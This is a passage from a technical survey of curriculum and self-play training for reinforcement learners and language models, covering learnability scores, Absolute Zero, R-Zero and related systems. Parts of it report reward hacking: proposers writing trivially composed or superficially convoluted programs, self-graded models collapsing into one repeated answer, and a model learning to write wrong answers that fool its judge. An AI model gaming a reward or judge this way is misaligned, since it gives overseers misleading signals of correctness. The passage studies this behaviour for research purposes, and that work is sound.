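|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling for Learnability | 9,797 | 8,284 | 9,864 |
| Random levels | 9,386 | 7,096 | 9,643 |
| Replay with maximum Monte Carlo | 9,625 | 6,843 | 9,820 |
| ACCEL with maximum Monte Carlo | 9,459 | 4,943 | 9,836 |
| Exact regret | 9,835 | not tested | not tested |

With four robots on the same map, replay and ACCEL did worse than training on random levels. In mazes, the overall results were close, but Sampling for Learnability was clearly ahead on the worst levels. That lead disappeared in mazes with at most half the usual number of walls. The method also beat replay and random selection in XLand-Minigrid, a collection of three million small grid games with different rules and goals.

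The exact-regret method in the last row scored levels by 1 − p and drew only solvable levels. It did about as well as Sampling for Learnability, which suggests that the problem was the estimates of regret, not regret itself. It did poorly when the researchers also let it draw unsolvable levels, because those levels got the highest score.

Rutherford and colleagues did not include PAIRED, but Mead and colleagues later trained solvers with both PAIRED and Sampling for Learnability in ordinary mazes. PAIRED did about as well as random levels, and solvers trained on random levels solved an average of 76% of hand-designed tests, compared with 88% for Sampling for Learnability.

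Part of the benefit came from excluding levels that the solver always or never solves. A version that scored all other levels equally, much as *DAPO* and Goal GAN do, still beat replay and ACCEL in JaxNav. It did worse than p(1−p), so the shape of the score also mattered. Moving the peak from p = 0.5 to 0.6 gave slightly better results, while a peak at 0.99 gave poor ones, even though that version also scored zero at both extremes. Replay and ACCEL also improved when they used learnability instead of maximum Monte Carlo.

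### Errors from too few attempts

With n attempts at a level, the typical error in the estimate of the solve rate p is √(p(1−p)/n). For a level that the solver solves half the time, the error is 0.25 with four attempts and still 0.05 with 100.

Picking the highest-scoring levels from a long list makes the problem worse. Suppose the 5,000 levels include 100 that the solver solves half the time and 4,000 that it solves 90% of the time, and the gate accepts any level with an estimated score of at least 0.24. The table shows how many of each kind it accepts on average.

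| Attempts per level | Accepted levels with true p = 0.5 | Accepted levels with true p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38 | 194 |
| 10 | 66 | 51 |
| 20 | 74 | 2 |
| 40 | 85 | 0 |

With four attempts per level, the solver has nearly mastered more than 80% of the accepted levels. Each nearly mastered level has only a 5% chance of looking half-solved, but there are 40 times as many of them as levels that really are half-solved. Hard levels can also be rejected by chance, as they were in Goal GAN. Even with ten attempts, a level with a true solve rate of 0.1 has a 35% chance of scoring zero because the solver fails every attempt.

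A JaxNav robot moves at most 10 centimetres per time step, so 2,000 steps allow no more than about 20 trips of ten metres. Longer routes allow fewer attempts, which makes their learnability estimates less reliable. Cutting the steps to 1,000 made the results slightly worse, and raising them to 4,000 did not improve them.

In JaxNav, one round of scoring takes 10 million time steps, compared with about 6.6 million steps of training before the next round, and the system discards 98% of the levels it scores. Scoring was still fast because the simulator ran thousands of levels in parallel and the solver did not learn from them. A full run with one robot took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for random levels. With four robots, it took about 25 hours, compared with 18 for ACCEL, and the researchers did not adjust their comparison of the two methods for the extra time. Scoring would take far longer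 with a slow simulator or a physical robot.

### What the score leaves out

Rutherford and colleagues restrict the score to pass-or-fail tasks without randomness. In these tasks, any variation between attempts comes from the solver's own choices, so practice can in principle remove it. But a task decided by a fair coin flip keeps the maximum learnability of 0.25 however long the solver trains. If 2% of the generator's levels were decided this way, a sample of 5,000 would contain about 100 of them, enough to fill the JaxNav store.

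Ruling out randomness does not fully solve the problem. If a level has a junction and a hidden goal, a solver that guesses evenly between the two paths succeeds half the time, so that level also keeps the maximum learnability score.

Learnability measures how difficult a level is now, not how much the solver improves on it. Suppose the solver initially solves two levels 50% of the time each. After a week of practice, it solves the first 90% of the time but is still at 50% on the second because its memory is too short for the route. The first level's score has fallen to 0.09 while the second still scores 0.25, so the gate now ranks the second level higher even though practice didn't help there. A reward for learning progress would have favoured the first level while the solver was improving on it.

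The score also doesn't measure novelty, because it is calculated for each level separately. The store could fill with near-copies of one maze that the agent solves half the time. A trained proposer might produce such copies, though a random generator seldom does. Preventing this requires a separate measure of novelty, which is the subject of *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025).

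### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Other researchers have adopted the score. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses it to choose environments because Rutherford and colleagues found a weakness in regret estimates. *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates research tasks for AI systems, uses Sampling for Learnability as the starting code for its environment design tasks. These uses don't test the score against alternatives. The project page by Rutherford and colleagues also points to Kinetix, whose general agent did far better with Sampling for Learnability than with other environment design methods.

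Regret estimates can still be useful. Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Discrete Environments*, found that regret-based methods generally beat traditional baselines in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, maximum Monte Carlo led to significantly better solvers than positive value loss, although both correlate with the solve rate, so that correlation alone does not determine how well an estimate works.

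*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* extends learnability to tasks with more than two possible scores. The obvious replacement for p(1−p) is the spread of the solver's returns on a level, but in several environments this was also high on levels where the solver did very badly. The new score therefore multiplies two terms:

score = standard deviation of returns on the level × closeness of the level's average return to the average over all levels

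The second term comes from a bell curve, so levels that are unusually easy or hard for the solver score low. In Craftax, a more complex game, solvers trained using this score beat those trained with the previous best environment design method. The extension still assumes that the environment has no randomness.

The same researchers also compared scores within their own training algorithm. In XLand-Minigrid, the algorithm clearly beat earlier methods only when it used learnability. In mazes, exact regret did far better than any alternative on the worst levels. They left out single-robot JaxNav because most methods already do very well there, which also limits how much the original results in that environment can show.

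Mead and colleagues provide the strongest challenge. They tested solvers on hand-designed levels in three environments, including Sokoban, a puzzle in which the solver pushes boxes onto marked squares. The table shows average solve rates over eight training runs.

| Training method | Mazes | Mazes with key and door | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| Sampling for Learnability | 88% | 68% | 2% |
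| Replay with maximum Monte Carlo | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| ACCEL with maximum Monte Carlo | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| Replay with maximised negative advantage | 92% | 84% | 36% |

Sampling for Learnability did well in ordinary mazes but fell behind in mazes with keys, and it failed almost completely in Sokoban. Mead and colleagues, whose own estimate uses the whole attempt, suggest that the learnability score discards too much information by using only the final outcome. For example, a solver that finds the key and then runs out of time gets the same zero as one that never moves.

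In Sokoban, most random levels are impossible because a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable. ACCEL can add or remove one box at a time, so difficulty can rise gradually. Replay lacks this advantage but still reached 36%. This may be because replay can keep a level for a long time after a rare success, while Sampling for Learnability replaces its store every 100 updates in these tests and must find solvable levels again each time.

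## Absolute Zero: a language model that writes its own programming puzzles

Puzzles about computer programs avoid the problem of impossible levels. Running a program on an input produces an output, so a puzzle about what the program does has a correct answer even if the proposer doesn't know it. Zhao and colleagues built the Absolute Zero Reasoner on this idea in 2025. A single language model proposes and solves the puzzles, and the correct answers come from running the programs in Python.

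### Three puzzles from one program

The proposer writes a short program and an input, and Python computes the output. Suppose the program drops the even numbers from a list and adds up the rest. For the input [3, 4, 5], Python returns 8. The system can turn such a program into three kinds of puzzle:

- Deduction: the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- Abduction: the solver sees the program and the output, and finds an input that produces it. Python runs the program on the solver's answer, so [1, 7] is also correct.
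- Induction: the proposer takes an existing program and writes ten new inputs and a short message about what the program does. The solver sees the message and five of the input-output pairs, and writes a program that must also work for the other five.

Training began with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The untrained model used it to write a starting stock of puzzles. For each new deduction or abduction puzzle, the proposer received a prompt containing six earlier ones from the stock and an instruction to write something different. Every valid puzzle joined the stock, whatever its reward.

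### What running the program can check

A proposed puzzle must pass three checks:

1. The program runs on the input without an error and returns something.
2. It uses none of a list of forbidden modules, which includes those for random numbers, dates and times, hashing and starting other programs.
3. It is deterministic, which the system tests by running it twice and comparing the outputs.

A proposal that fails any check earns −1, while a valid one earns at least 0.

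The last two checks target the coin toss, which defeats a reward based on solve rate. Running the program twice isn't enough, because a fair coin gives the same result twice half the time, but the ban on random numbers removes the usual source of chance. Hashing is also banned because, although it is deterministic, it scrambles the input so thoroughly that a solver could not realistically predict the output by reasoning. A proposer could still write its own scrambling arithmetic, which would pass every check.

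Python also prevents most wrong labels, and no puzzle is strictly impossible because each has a known answer. The answer is the output Python computed in a deduction puzzle, the proposer's own input in an abduction puzzle, and the original program in an induction puzzle. As with Alice's guarantee in asymmetric self-play, the solver may still be unable to find the answer.

The guarantee is weakest for induction, because many programs can fit five examples and the system does not check the message. In one example from the paper, the message is a request to find the rule, and its only hint is that the function turns a list of integers into a single integer. The function replaces each digit from 0 to 4 with another number and adds up the results. The first five examples happen to be enough to work out all five replacements, but only if the solver guesses the general form of the rule.

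### A reward that leans towards hard puzzles

The model attempts each new puzzle eight times, and the proposer's reward depends on the share of attempts that succeed:

reward = 0 if the observed solve rate is 0 or 1

reward = 1 − observed solve rate otherwise

Let p be the true solve rate and n the number of attempts. Without the first line, the reward would average 1 − p. The first line makes no difference when all attempts succeed, because the reward would be zero anyway. When all attempts fail, which happens with probability (1−p)^n, it lowers the reward from 1 to 0. Therefore

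expected reward = (1 − p) − (1 − p)^n

| True solve rate | Chance that all eight attempts fail | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 0.07 |
| 5% | 66% | 0.29 |
| 10% | 43% | 0.47 |
| 26% | 9% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.50 |
| 75% | almost 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% | almost 0 | 0.10 |

The expected reward is highest when the solve rate p is 1 − n^(−1/(n−1)), where n is the number of attempts. For eight attempts, this is about 0.26. A puzzle with a 5% solve rate has an expected reward almost three times as high as one with a 90% solve rate, whereas a reward of p(1−p) would favor the easier puzzle. Using more attempts to measure the solve rate more accurately would strengthen the preference for hard puzzles, and with 64 attempts the peak would move to a solve rate of about 6%.

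Zhao and colleagues call this a learnability reward, but it is closer to regret. Every puzzle has a correct answer, so the regret is 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate. The reward equals this regret unless every attempt fails, in which case it is zero. In earlier tests by Rutherford and colleagues, exact regret on solvable levels worked about as well as p(1−p).

Like p(1−p), the reward is also positive for puzzles whose answers the solver only guesses. Suppose a program's long, complicated calculation always ends in one of four values. A solver that picks one of them at random is right a quarter of the time, so the puzzle receives almost the maximum reward until the solver can follow the calculation.

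### Results and the proposer's share in them

The main experiments trained two 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an openly available language model. One was a general model and the other had extra training on code. The overall score gives equal weight to the average of three programming benchmarks and the average of six mathematics benchmarks.

The code version's score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 in programming and from 23.9 to 39.1 in mathematics, although it had practised only on programs. Its overall score was 50.4, higher than the 48.6 of the best comparison model, which had trained on 57,000 human-selected problems. In mathematics alone, the best model trained on human problems scored higher, at 45.8. The general version scored 46.8 overall, below four of the models trained on human data. The comparison models started from several versions of Qwen2.5, so the ranking does not isolate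 the effect of the training data.

The gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 with 14 billion. Llama 3.1, a weaker model with 8 billion parameters, gained 3.2 points, compared with the 4.5 it gained from training on human mathematics problems.

To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time from the general 7-billion version:

| Version | Overall score |
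|---|---|
| Before training | 39.8 |
| Deduction puzzles only | 43.3 |
| No induction puzzles | 43.8 |
| No earlier puzzles in the proposer's prompt | 43.8 |
| No training of the proposer role | 45.4 |
| Full method | 46.8 |

Training the proposer role accounts for only 1.4 of the 7 points gained. Showing it earlier puzzles added 3. However, the proposer changed even without its own reward, because it shares its weights with the solver, which was still being trained. The 1.4-point difference is also uncertain, since two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each.

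### Easy puzzles in complicated code

The paper's appendix describes several unsuccessful attempts to improve the proposer. In one, half of the proposals had to build on one to three earlier programs, so that difficulty would accumulate. If g is an earlier program, the new program f was supposed to do something further with g(x). The model often made f return g(x) unchanged, which satisfied the requirement but added no difficulty. The composed programs made no significant difference to performance. Zhao and colleagues suggest running both programs and penalising the proposer when the outputs match, but they did not test this.

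The researchers also tried adding standard measures of code complexity to the reward, without much benefit. Two rewards for diversity made no significant difference either. One measured how much the new program would have to be edited to match the examples in the prompt, and the other favoured inputs and outputs that had rarely occurred before. Complexity and diversity both rose during training even without these rewards.

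Some of the complexity may have been superficial. When the solver wrote its own version of a proposer's program, its code was on average slightly simpler, and the researchers conclude that the proposer often made code look more convoluted. In one of their printed examples, misleading comments describe rebuilding a matrix from a jumbled list and changing the prime numbers in it. The program uses only the list's length, and the step that should change the primes leaves every number as it was, so any list of 20 items is a correct answer to the abduction puzzle.

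Some programs also revealed information about the answer in variables defined outside the main function. Removing these variables lowered performance on the self-play tasks, so the researchers left them in. They suggest that the solver still learns something by reasoning towards an answer it can already see. Removing comments also lowered performance, perhaps because some puzzles could be solved only with hints in the comments.

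### Harder puzzles, and an easier target

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested whether the puzzles became harder during training. They took 800 deduction puzzles from different stages of a training run and had both the trained model and the original model attempt each one eight times. Puzzles from later stages had lower solve rates and longer answers. The trained model varied its answer length with difficulty more than the original did.

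They then changed the proposer's reward so that it peaked at a solve rate of one half:

reward = 1 − 2 × |observed solve rate − 0.5|

This reverses the order of very hard and very easy puzzles. With eight attempts, a puzzle that the solver gets right 5% of the time earns an average reward of about 0.10, and one that it gets right 90% of the time earns about 0.20. The easier target reduced final accuracy by 2%. The difference is small, but it doesn't support the idea that the original reward favored puzzles that were too hard. GRPO updates are strongest on tasks solved half the time, but rewarding the proposer for those tasks did not help.

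### Other ways to reward difficulty

Three systems from 2026 use a similar loop but reward the proposer differently. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trains models to call software tools, for example to book a flight. The proposer writes a user's request, a list of tools and the call that should fulfill the request. Rules check that the tool is on the list, that the call includes every required setting and that the values appear in the request, but no outside program computes the answer. Before the solver trains on a task, the system also checks whether the solver's answers agree with the proposer's. This removes some tasks that the proposer answered incorrectly, but it can also remove hard tasks that the proposer answered correctly.

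The difficulty reward in Tool-R0 is 1 for any solve rate between 0.25 and 0.75 and falls gradually outside this band. The reward is constant within the band to allow for errors in the solve rate, which is estimated from eight attempts.

Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, use self-play to prepare a model for one hard programming problem. The proposer reads the target problem and writes related practice problems. It writes each program first and then a question to fit it, which makes a mismatch between question and answer less likely. A filter rejects programs that crash, run too long or always return the same output, and the proposer receives a fixed penalty for each rejection. The reward is the one Chae and colleagues had tried, which peaks at one half.

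The table compares the three difficulty rewards for the same results:

| Successes out of 8 | Absolute Zero | Test-Time Self-Play | Tool-R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

In Tool-R0, removing the difficulty reward lowered the average score from 47.8 to 43.5. Rewarding only tasks inside the difficulty band gave 44.1, almost as low. Most of the benefit therefore came from lowering the reward gradually outside the band, probably because a proposer that misses the band can then still get a higher reward by moving closer to it.

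Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, avoid paying for the solve rate directly, because estimating it for every proposal requires many extra attempts. Their system, OPT-Zero, works on problems such as choosing how much of each product a factory should make to earn the most profit within its limits. The proposer writes a story, the matching equations and a program to solve them. Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, computes the best value from the equations. The solver sees only the story and must recover both the equations and the program. The proposer's reward is

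reward = validity × code score × structure score

Validity is 0 or 1, and the code score is 1 if the proposer's program finds the same value as Gurobi and 0.3 otherwise. The structure score ranges from 0.2 to 1. It rises with the number of variables and distinct constraints, up to target sizes, and with how closely the constraints depend on one another. Repeating constraints, leaving variables unused or joining two unrelated problems lowers the score. The targets are based on the problems that the solver currently gets right between about a quarter and three quarters of the time, so the solve rate still influences the reward indirectly.

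### Valid problems that the solver never solves

In OPT-Zero, the solver failed all eight attempts on 55.7% of the problems that had passed Gurobi's check. It succeeded one to six times on 32.3% and seven or eight times on the remaining 12.0%. A filter removed every problem with eight failures or eight successes, which kept more than half of the valid problems out of the solver's training data.

Some of these problems were probably too hard. Others may have been impossible, because Gurobi checks the equations but not the story. If the story leaves out a cost that appears in the equations, the solver can't recover the right answer. The proposer's prompt requires every number to appear in the story, but the checks don't enforce this. A single success in eight attempts is good evidence that the story contains enough information, so the gate also serves as a rough check on the story, though it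 discards the hardest sound problems too.

The reward for structure helped. When a simple reward of 1 for a correct proposal and 0 for anything else replaced it, OPT-Zero's average score over six benchmarks fell from 81.6 to 76.7, little better than the 75.1 it reached without training the proposer. Jiang and colleagues also compared their reward with one based on the solve rate, which did worse on all six benchmarks. However, they trained the solve-rate version with a different learning algorithm, so the comparison does not show which reward is better.

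### How much a trained proposer adds

Three of these systems were also tested without the proposer's reward, each on its own benchmarks:

| System | Before training | Solver trained, proposer not rewarded | Both trained | Share of the gain without the proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, general 7-billion version | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 80% |
| Tool-R0, 1.5 billion parameters | 24.9 | 41.7 | 47.8 | 73% |
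| OPT-Zero, 8 billion parameters | 56.2 | 75.1 | 81.6 | 74% |

In each case, at least about three quarters of the improvement came from training the solver on problems from an unrewarded proposer. The checks and filters were still in place, so a model can supply a useful curriculum just by being asked for problems, as long as the bad ones are removed. Rewarding the proposer added a smaller but consistent gain.

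Results differ across systems on whether the two roles should share weights. In Tool-R0, sharing them cut the score from 47.8 to 30.4, which Acikgoz and colleagues attribute to conflicting updates from the two rewards. Yoshiyama and colleagues saw similar conflicts and gave each role its own small set of trainable weights. In OPT-Zero, by contrast, training only the solver role led the proposer to write correct problems more often. Both of its roles write equations and code, so practice in one carries over to the other more readily than in Tool-R0, where the proposer invents requests and tools while the solver makes precise tool calls.

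### Where the gains stop

Tool-R0 improved quickly in its first round of self-play. When training was extended to five rounds, the smaller models peaked at around the third and then levelled off or declined slightly. A 3-billion-parameter model was still improving after five rounds. Its gain after the standard three, however, was only 4.5 points, compared with 23 for the 1.5-billion model. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that in small models the proposer's tasks and the solver's abilities soon match, and neither then helps the other improve.

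Self-play may also be limited by what the model could already do before training. Chae and colleagues gave the Absolute Zero model and the original model it was trained from many attempts at each test problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained model did better with few attempts, but the original did slightly better with many, though that difference was not statistically significant. Self-play seems to have made correct answers more frequent without enabling the model to solve new problems. Training also made the model's outputs less varied, which makes it less likely to discover new solutions.

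Test-Time Self-Play shows the same limit on individual problems. Yoshiyama and colleagues selected recent competition problems that the original model, Qwen3-8B, solved sometimes but less than 70% of the time. Self-play raised the share of correct submissions by 35 percentage points, mostly within the first ten training steps, without any way to check answers to the target problem. It barely helped on problems the original model solved no more than 10% of the time. The proposer apparently could not write practice problems that led from the model's existing skills to the solution.

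They also warn that the proposer may drift towards problems that earn a high reward but do not help with the target. Running the code cannot prevent this, because an irrelevant problem can have a correct answer and a solve rate of exactly one half.

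## R-Zero: questions graded by majority vote

Python can compute the answer to a puzzle about a program, but most mathematics questions written in words come with no program to grade them. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) builds a self-proposed curriculum for such questions without an outside checker. The solver answers each question ten times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct.

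### A reward for split votes

R-Zero starts with two copies of one language model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them in turn. One round has five steps.

1. The proposer writes questions. Its prompt asks for new competition problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve.
2. The solver answers each question ten times, and the commonest answer becomes the pseudo-label.
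3. The proposer trains with GRPO, earning the most when half of the answers match the pseudo-label.
4. The trained proposer writes 8,000 new questions, and the solver again answers each one ten times. A gate keeps the questions on which three to seven answers match the pseudo-label.
5. The solver trains on these questions with GRPO, earning 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other.

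If agreement is the share of the ten answers that match the pseudo-label, then

uncertainty reward = 1 − 2 × |agreement − 0.5|

proposer's reward = max(0, uncertainty reward − repetition penalty)

A question scores 1 if five answers match, 0.6 if three or seven match, and 0 if ten match. Its penalty grows with the number of similarly worded questions in the same batch.

Chae and colleagues tried the same difficulty formula in Absolute Zero, where the solve rate measured correctness. In R-Zero, the solve rate measures only how consistent the solver's answers are.

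Grading by majority vote weakens the theoretical case for the reward. Huang and colleagues cite a result that a solver's distance from the best policy is at least proportional to p(1−p), where p is its chance of earning the reward. But when the vote supplies the labels, the best policy is the one that always matches the vote, even when the vote is wrong.

### How a question with no answer passes

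Suppose the proposer writes, "A farmer has some sheep. Is the number of sheep even?" Nothing in the question supports either answer, so suppose the solver says yes or no at random. Its ten answers then split like ten coin tosses:

| Split of the answers | Probability | Uncertainty reward | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 24.6% | 1.0 | keeps |
| 6–4 | 41.0% | 0.8 | keeps |
| 7–3 | 23.4% | 0.6 | keeps |
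| 8–2 | 8.8% | 0.4 | rejects |
| 9–1 | 2.0% | 0.2 | rejects |
| 10–0 | 0.2% | 0 | rejects |

The question passes the gate 89% of the time and earns an average of 0.75 out of 1 before the repetition penalty. The next table compares it with other questions, assuming that the solver's wrong answers to a sound question are all different.

| Question | Chance of passing the gate | Average uncertainty reward |
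|---|---|---|
| Sound, solver right 90% of the time | 7% | 0.20 |
| Sound, solver right 50% of the time | 89% | 0.75 |
| Sound, solver right 10% of the time | 7% | 0.27 |
| Unanswerable, two equally likely guesses | 89% | 0.75 |
| Unanswerable, four equally likely guesses | almost 100% | 0.80 |

Disagreement can mean that a question is hard or meaningless, and the reward does not distinguish between the two. A meaningless question with four plausible answers even earns more than a sound question of ideal difficulty.

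The vote fixes the label before training, whereas a checker that tosses a coin would grade each attempt at random. If the vote on the farmer's sheep comes out as "yes", the solver can learn to answer "yes" to that question, and perhaps to any question that lacks information. Its answers then agree more often, which looks like progress.

A gate could also compare the votes for the two most common answers, as *Learning What to Practice* (2026) does. A 6–4 split between yes and no is close, but when five answers are correct and the other five are all different mistakes, the correct answer gets five votes and each of the others gets one. A gate that requires a clear lead would therefore reject the guessed yes/no question and keep the sound one. It would also reject a sound question that has one common wrong answer.

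### Three rounds of gains, then a decline

The main experiments used four models from two families. After three rounds, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 6.5 points for Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, and by 5.5 for Qwen3-8B. Two models derived from Llama gained 2.7 and 2.1 points. Qwen3-4B's average on three tests of general reasoning also rose, from 26.3 to 31.2, although it had trained only on mathematics.

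Training the proposer mattered more for R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model than it did in Absolute Zero. It accounted for 3.7 of the 5.5 points the model gained in the first round, and the other 1.8 came from an untrained proposer's questions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, training the proposer accounted for 1.5 of 4.2 points.

The size of the gain depends on the starting score. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with R-Zero, measured the untrained 4-billion-parameter model at 46.2 instead of 42.6. Its run of R-Zero peaked at 49.1, the same as the original, so the gain was 2.9 points instead of 6.5.

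The table includes a fourth round for the 4-billion-parameter model and a version in which one model played both roles. Gemini, Google's language model, judged whether the pseudo-labels were correct.

| Round | Score, separate models | Correct labels | Score, one shared model | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – | 42.6 | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
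| 3 | 49.1 | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

The shared model peaked after one round, and its labels were worse throughout. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model becomes overconfident when it answers questions it wrote itself.

R-Zero also checked the labels against GPT-4o's answers to 200 questions from each of the first three rounds. Label accuracy fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. The two graders' accuracy figures differ by up to 14 points, but both decline steeply. The decline is partly due to harder questions, as the first-round solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's. Each new solver still got about half of its own round's questions right, so the proposer was meeting its target even as the labels got worse.

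Neither check distinguishes questions that were answered wrongly from questions that have no answer. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, examine 200 questions from each of five rounds. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. Only 27.6% of the questions the gate kept in round five were valid.

The gate therefore raised the proportion of invalid questions, as expected from the coin-toss example. Its upper limit removes questions that the solver answers consistently, which are probably mostly valid, and it keeps questions with split votes, which guesswork tends to produce. Yet Huang and colleagues found that removing the gate lowered the mathematics score from 48.1 to 47.4 and the general reasoning score from 30.4 to 24.3. They argue that questions with very little agreement are often ambiguous, so rejecting them improves the data. The gate can also help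 by removing questions that are too easy for the solver to learn from, even if it detects invalid ones poorly.

### Are wrong labels to blame?

Smaller models declined sooner. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first round, while the 4-billion model peaked after the third and dropped sharply in the fourth. Huang and colleagues argue that wrong labels are not the main cause, because the decline does not begin at any fixed level of label accuracy. The labels were 70.6% correct when the smallest model peaked and 48.8% correct when the 4-billion model did.

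That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the damage comes from the labels used after the peak. The smallest model got worse in round two, when 53.4% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving in round three with 48.8%. These figures differ by less than five points, and each has an error of about two points because it comes from a sample of 500 questions. A larger model may also tolerate more wrong labels than a smaller one, so wrong labels could still be the main cause of the damage in both.

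Li and colleagues tested the effect of invalid questions by training the 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of 1,273 questions each. Both sets contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original set, and GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them in the second, trying to keep the subject and difficulty the same. The model scored 49.9 after training on the repaired set and 46.5 after training on the original, barely above its untrained score of 46.2. GPT-5.6-Sol may have improved the questions in other ways too, but invalid questions clearly contributed to the damage.

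They also continued R-Zero for ten rounds. Its score peaked in round three, as in the original experiments, and ended 11.6 points below the untrained model's. Besides the invalid questions, they found that the proposer kept generating the same few types of problem, so the decline probably has more than one cause.

### When agreement becomes the goal

Self-grading can fail even when every question is sound. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used existing mathematics problems instead of a proposer. The model answered each problem 32 times and earned a reward for each answer that matched the most common one. On two of three training sets, its best score on new problems about matched that of a model trained on the true answers. On the third and hardest, the problem set from *DAPO*, its score was similar to that model's at first, but peaked after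 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed.

At that point, the reward suddenly rose while accuracy fell. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This maximizes the reward because the model's answers always match one another.

Shafayat and colleagues prevented the collapse by generating all the pseudo-labels with the original model before training and never updating them. The labels still contained the original model's mistakes, but training was stable and performance was comparable to the best reached with updated labels. This supports the view of Huang and colleagues that the proportion of wrong labels does not fully explain collapse. A model that helps to set its own labels during training can change them to suit its answers, which fixed labels prevent.

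He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain mathematically how voting strengthens whatever the model already prefers. Let m be the probability of the leading answer to a question. If training could fully optimise the reward against one vote, the new probability would be

new m = m × e^(1/β) ÷ (m × e^(1/β) + 1 − m)

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the previous policy. This multiplies the odds of the leading answer by e^(1/β) and shrinks all the others in proportion.

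Suppose the multiplier is 2, and the model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time and various other answers the remaining 30%. After three such updates, the wrong answer has a probability of 84% and the right one 8%. Real updates achieve only part of this shift, but He and colleagues prove that the leading answer's probability approaches 1 if that answer stays in the lead and every update strengthens it. Self-grading can therefore make a correct answer more reliable when it already wins the vote, but cannot by itself promote a correct answer that loses.

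In one experiment, the researchers chose 32 problems for which nearly all of the original model's majority votes were wrong. Training with those votes as labels still improved results on other problems. The researchers suggest that the training made the model more decisive in general, which helps wherever its preferred answer is already correct.

With larger training sets, the benefit was temporary. He et al. compared majority voting with four rewards for the model's confidence in its own output, and with all five, performance improved and then declined. Majority voting was among the slowest to decline, but even the most stable settings collapsed at about 1,000 steps. The timing also varied by model. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, failed by step 40, while a Qwen model with 1.5 billion lasted until about step 200. Larger models therefore don't always resist collapse better, although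 they did in R-Zero's tests within one model family.

These experiments used fixed sets of human-written problems, so they do not test a proposer. R-Zero adds a further risk because its proposer searches for questions on which the vote is split, and a split vote makes the GRPO update stronger but its direction less trustworthy. Shafayat and colleagues found that training on the third of the problems easiest for the original model greatly delayed collapse. They could choose these problems without an answer key by looking for high agreement. R-Zero's gate rejects any question with eight or more matching answers, even though those votes are the most likely to be right.

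### Judges that learn to accept wrong answers

A language model can also grade without an answer key by judging whether a proposed answer is correct. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on school mathematics problems. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each problem, judged them itself, and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou hid the true answers from the model and used them only to check the results.

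After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but only about 20% were correct, the same as before. The model had learned to write wrong answers that convinced the judge more often. When Zhou rewarded it for correctness instead, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy did not widen, so the original reward had caused the widening.

Other models also accepted many of the wrong answers. A panel of three judges from different model families, all of which had to agree, accepted 55% of them even in the training run where it did best. Training against the panel raised its acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%. Systems that use several models in place of an outside check may have a similar problem. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), for example, rewards a proposer for questions on which several solvers disagree. These solvers aren't asked to approve an answer,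 as the panel was, but they can still share the same mistakes.

The judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when the prompt told it to recompute the solution. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%, even though the proposed answer was visible throughout. When the training reward came from a judge that solved the problem without seeing the proposed answer, the judge's acceptance of wrong answers stayed at about zero, but accuracy stayed flat.

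This worked because the judge was much better at the problems than the model it was grading. Zhou had deliberately prevented the answering model from reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy near 20%, while the judge could solve 93% of the problems. On programming tasks, answering first helped a judge with 8 billion parameters but hurt one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Judges also accepted fewer wrong answers when the answering model was accurate, since there were fewer to accept. When Zhou let the models reason at length, they answered 76% to 88% correctly, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 to 13 points.

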